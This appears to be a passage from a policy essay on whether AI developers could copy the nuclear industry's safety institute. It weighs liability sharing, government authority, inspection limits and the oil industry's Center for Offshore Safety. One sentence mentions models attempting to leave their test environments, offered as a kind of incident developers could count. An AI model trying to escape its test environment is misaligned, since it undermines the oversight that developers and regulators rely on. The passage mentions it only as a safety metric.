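But AI companies don't pay for each other's accidents. If an OpenAI model caused $10 billion in damage, Anthropic and Google would owe nothing, and they might win some of OpenAI's customers. A nuclear utility in the 1980s usually had a local monopoly and prices set by the state, so it could teach another utility to run a safer plant without losing business. An AI developer that shares a better way to train safe models could be giving away a competitive advantage, because the same technique may make the models more useful.

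AI developers also have a weaker public authority behind them, at least in the United States. Europe can fine developers under its AI Act. The American government showed in June that it could make Anthropic switch off two models in an evening, which is a powerful threat. But Anthropic had no published rule it could have followed to avoid the order, whereas a nuclear utility knows that it needs a licence and roughly what could make it lose that licence. A threat without published rules encourages companies to stay on good terms with officials, which may have little to do with safety.

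The reported plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI set out no penalties, so a member might be able to break its rules without being penalized, much as chemical companies could break their industry's own rules in the 1990s.

The comparison with nuclear power has other limits. Inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades and compare it with dozens of similar ones, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. Open-weight models, unlike reactors, can be copied anywhere. Nuclear plants also have frequent small problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, that let inspectors spot a badly run plant before a disaster. AI developers could count comparable events, such as a model's attempts to leave its test environment, but they would have to agree on what to count and report it honestly.

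The oil industry is probably a better guide to what would happen if AI developers copied INPO. President Obama's commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission recommended creating one but warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, because it also lobbies for the industry. Despite this warning, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

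Governments could create some of the conditions that AI developers lack. For example, a law could make each large developer pay part of the cost when another developer's model causes a disaster, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. If liability were capped at 5% of annual revenue, a developer with $40 billion in revenue could owe up to $2 billion for a competitor's failure, and one with $100 million could owe up to $5 million. The larger developer would then want to know whether its competitors' safeguards worked. It could also use its liability as an excuse to demand their secrets or to push for rules that only it could meet, so inspectors who don't work for it would have to check the safeguards.
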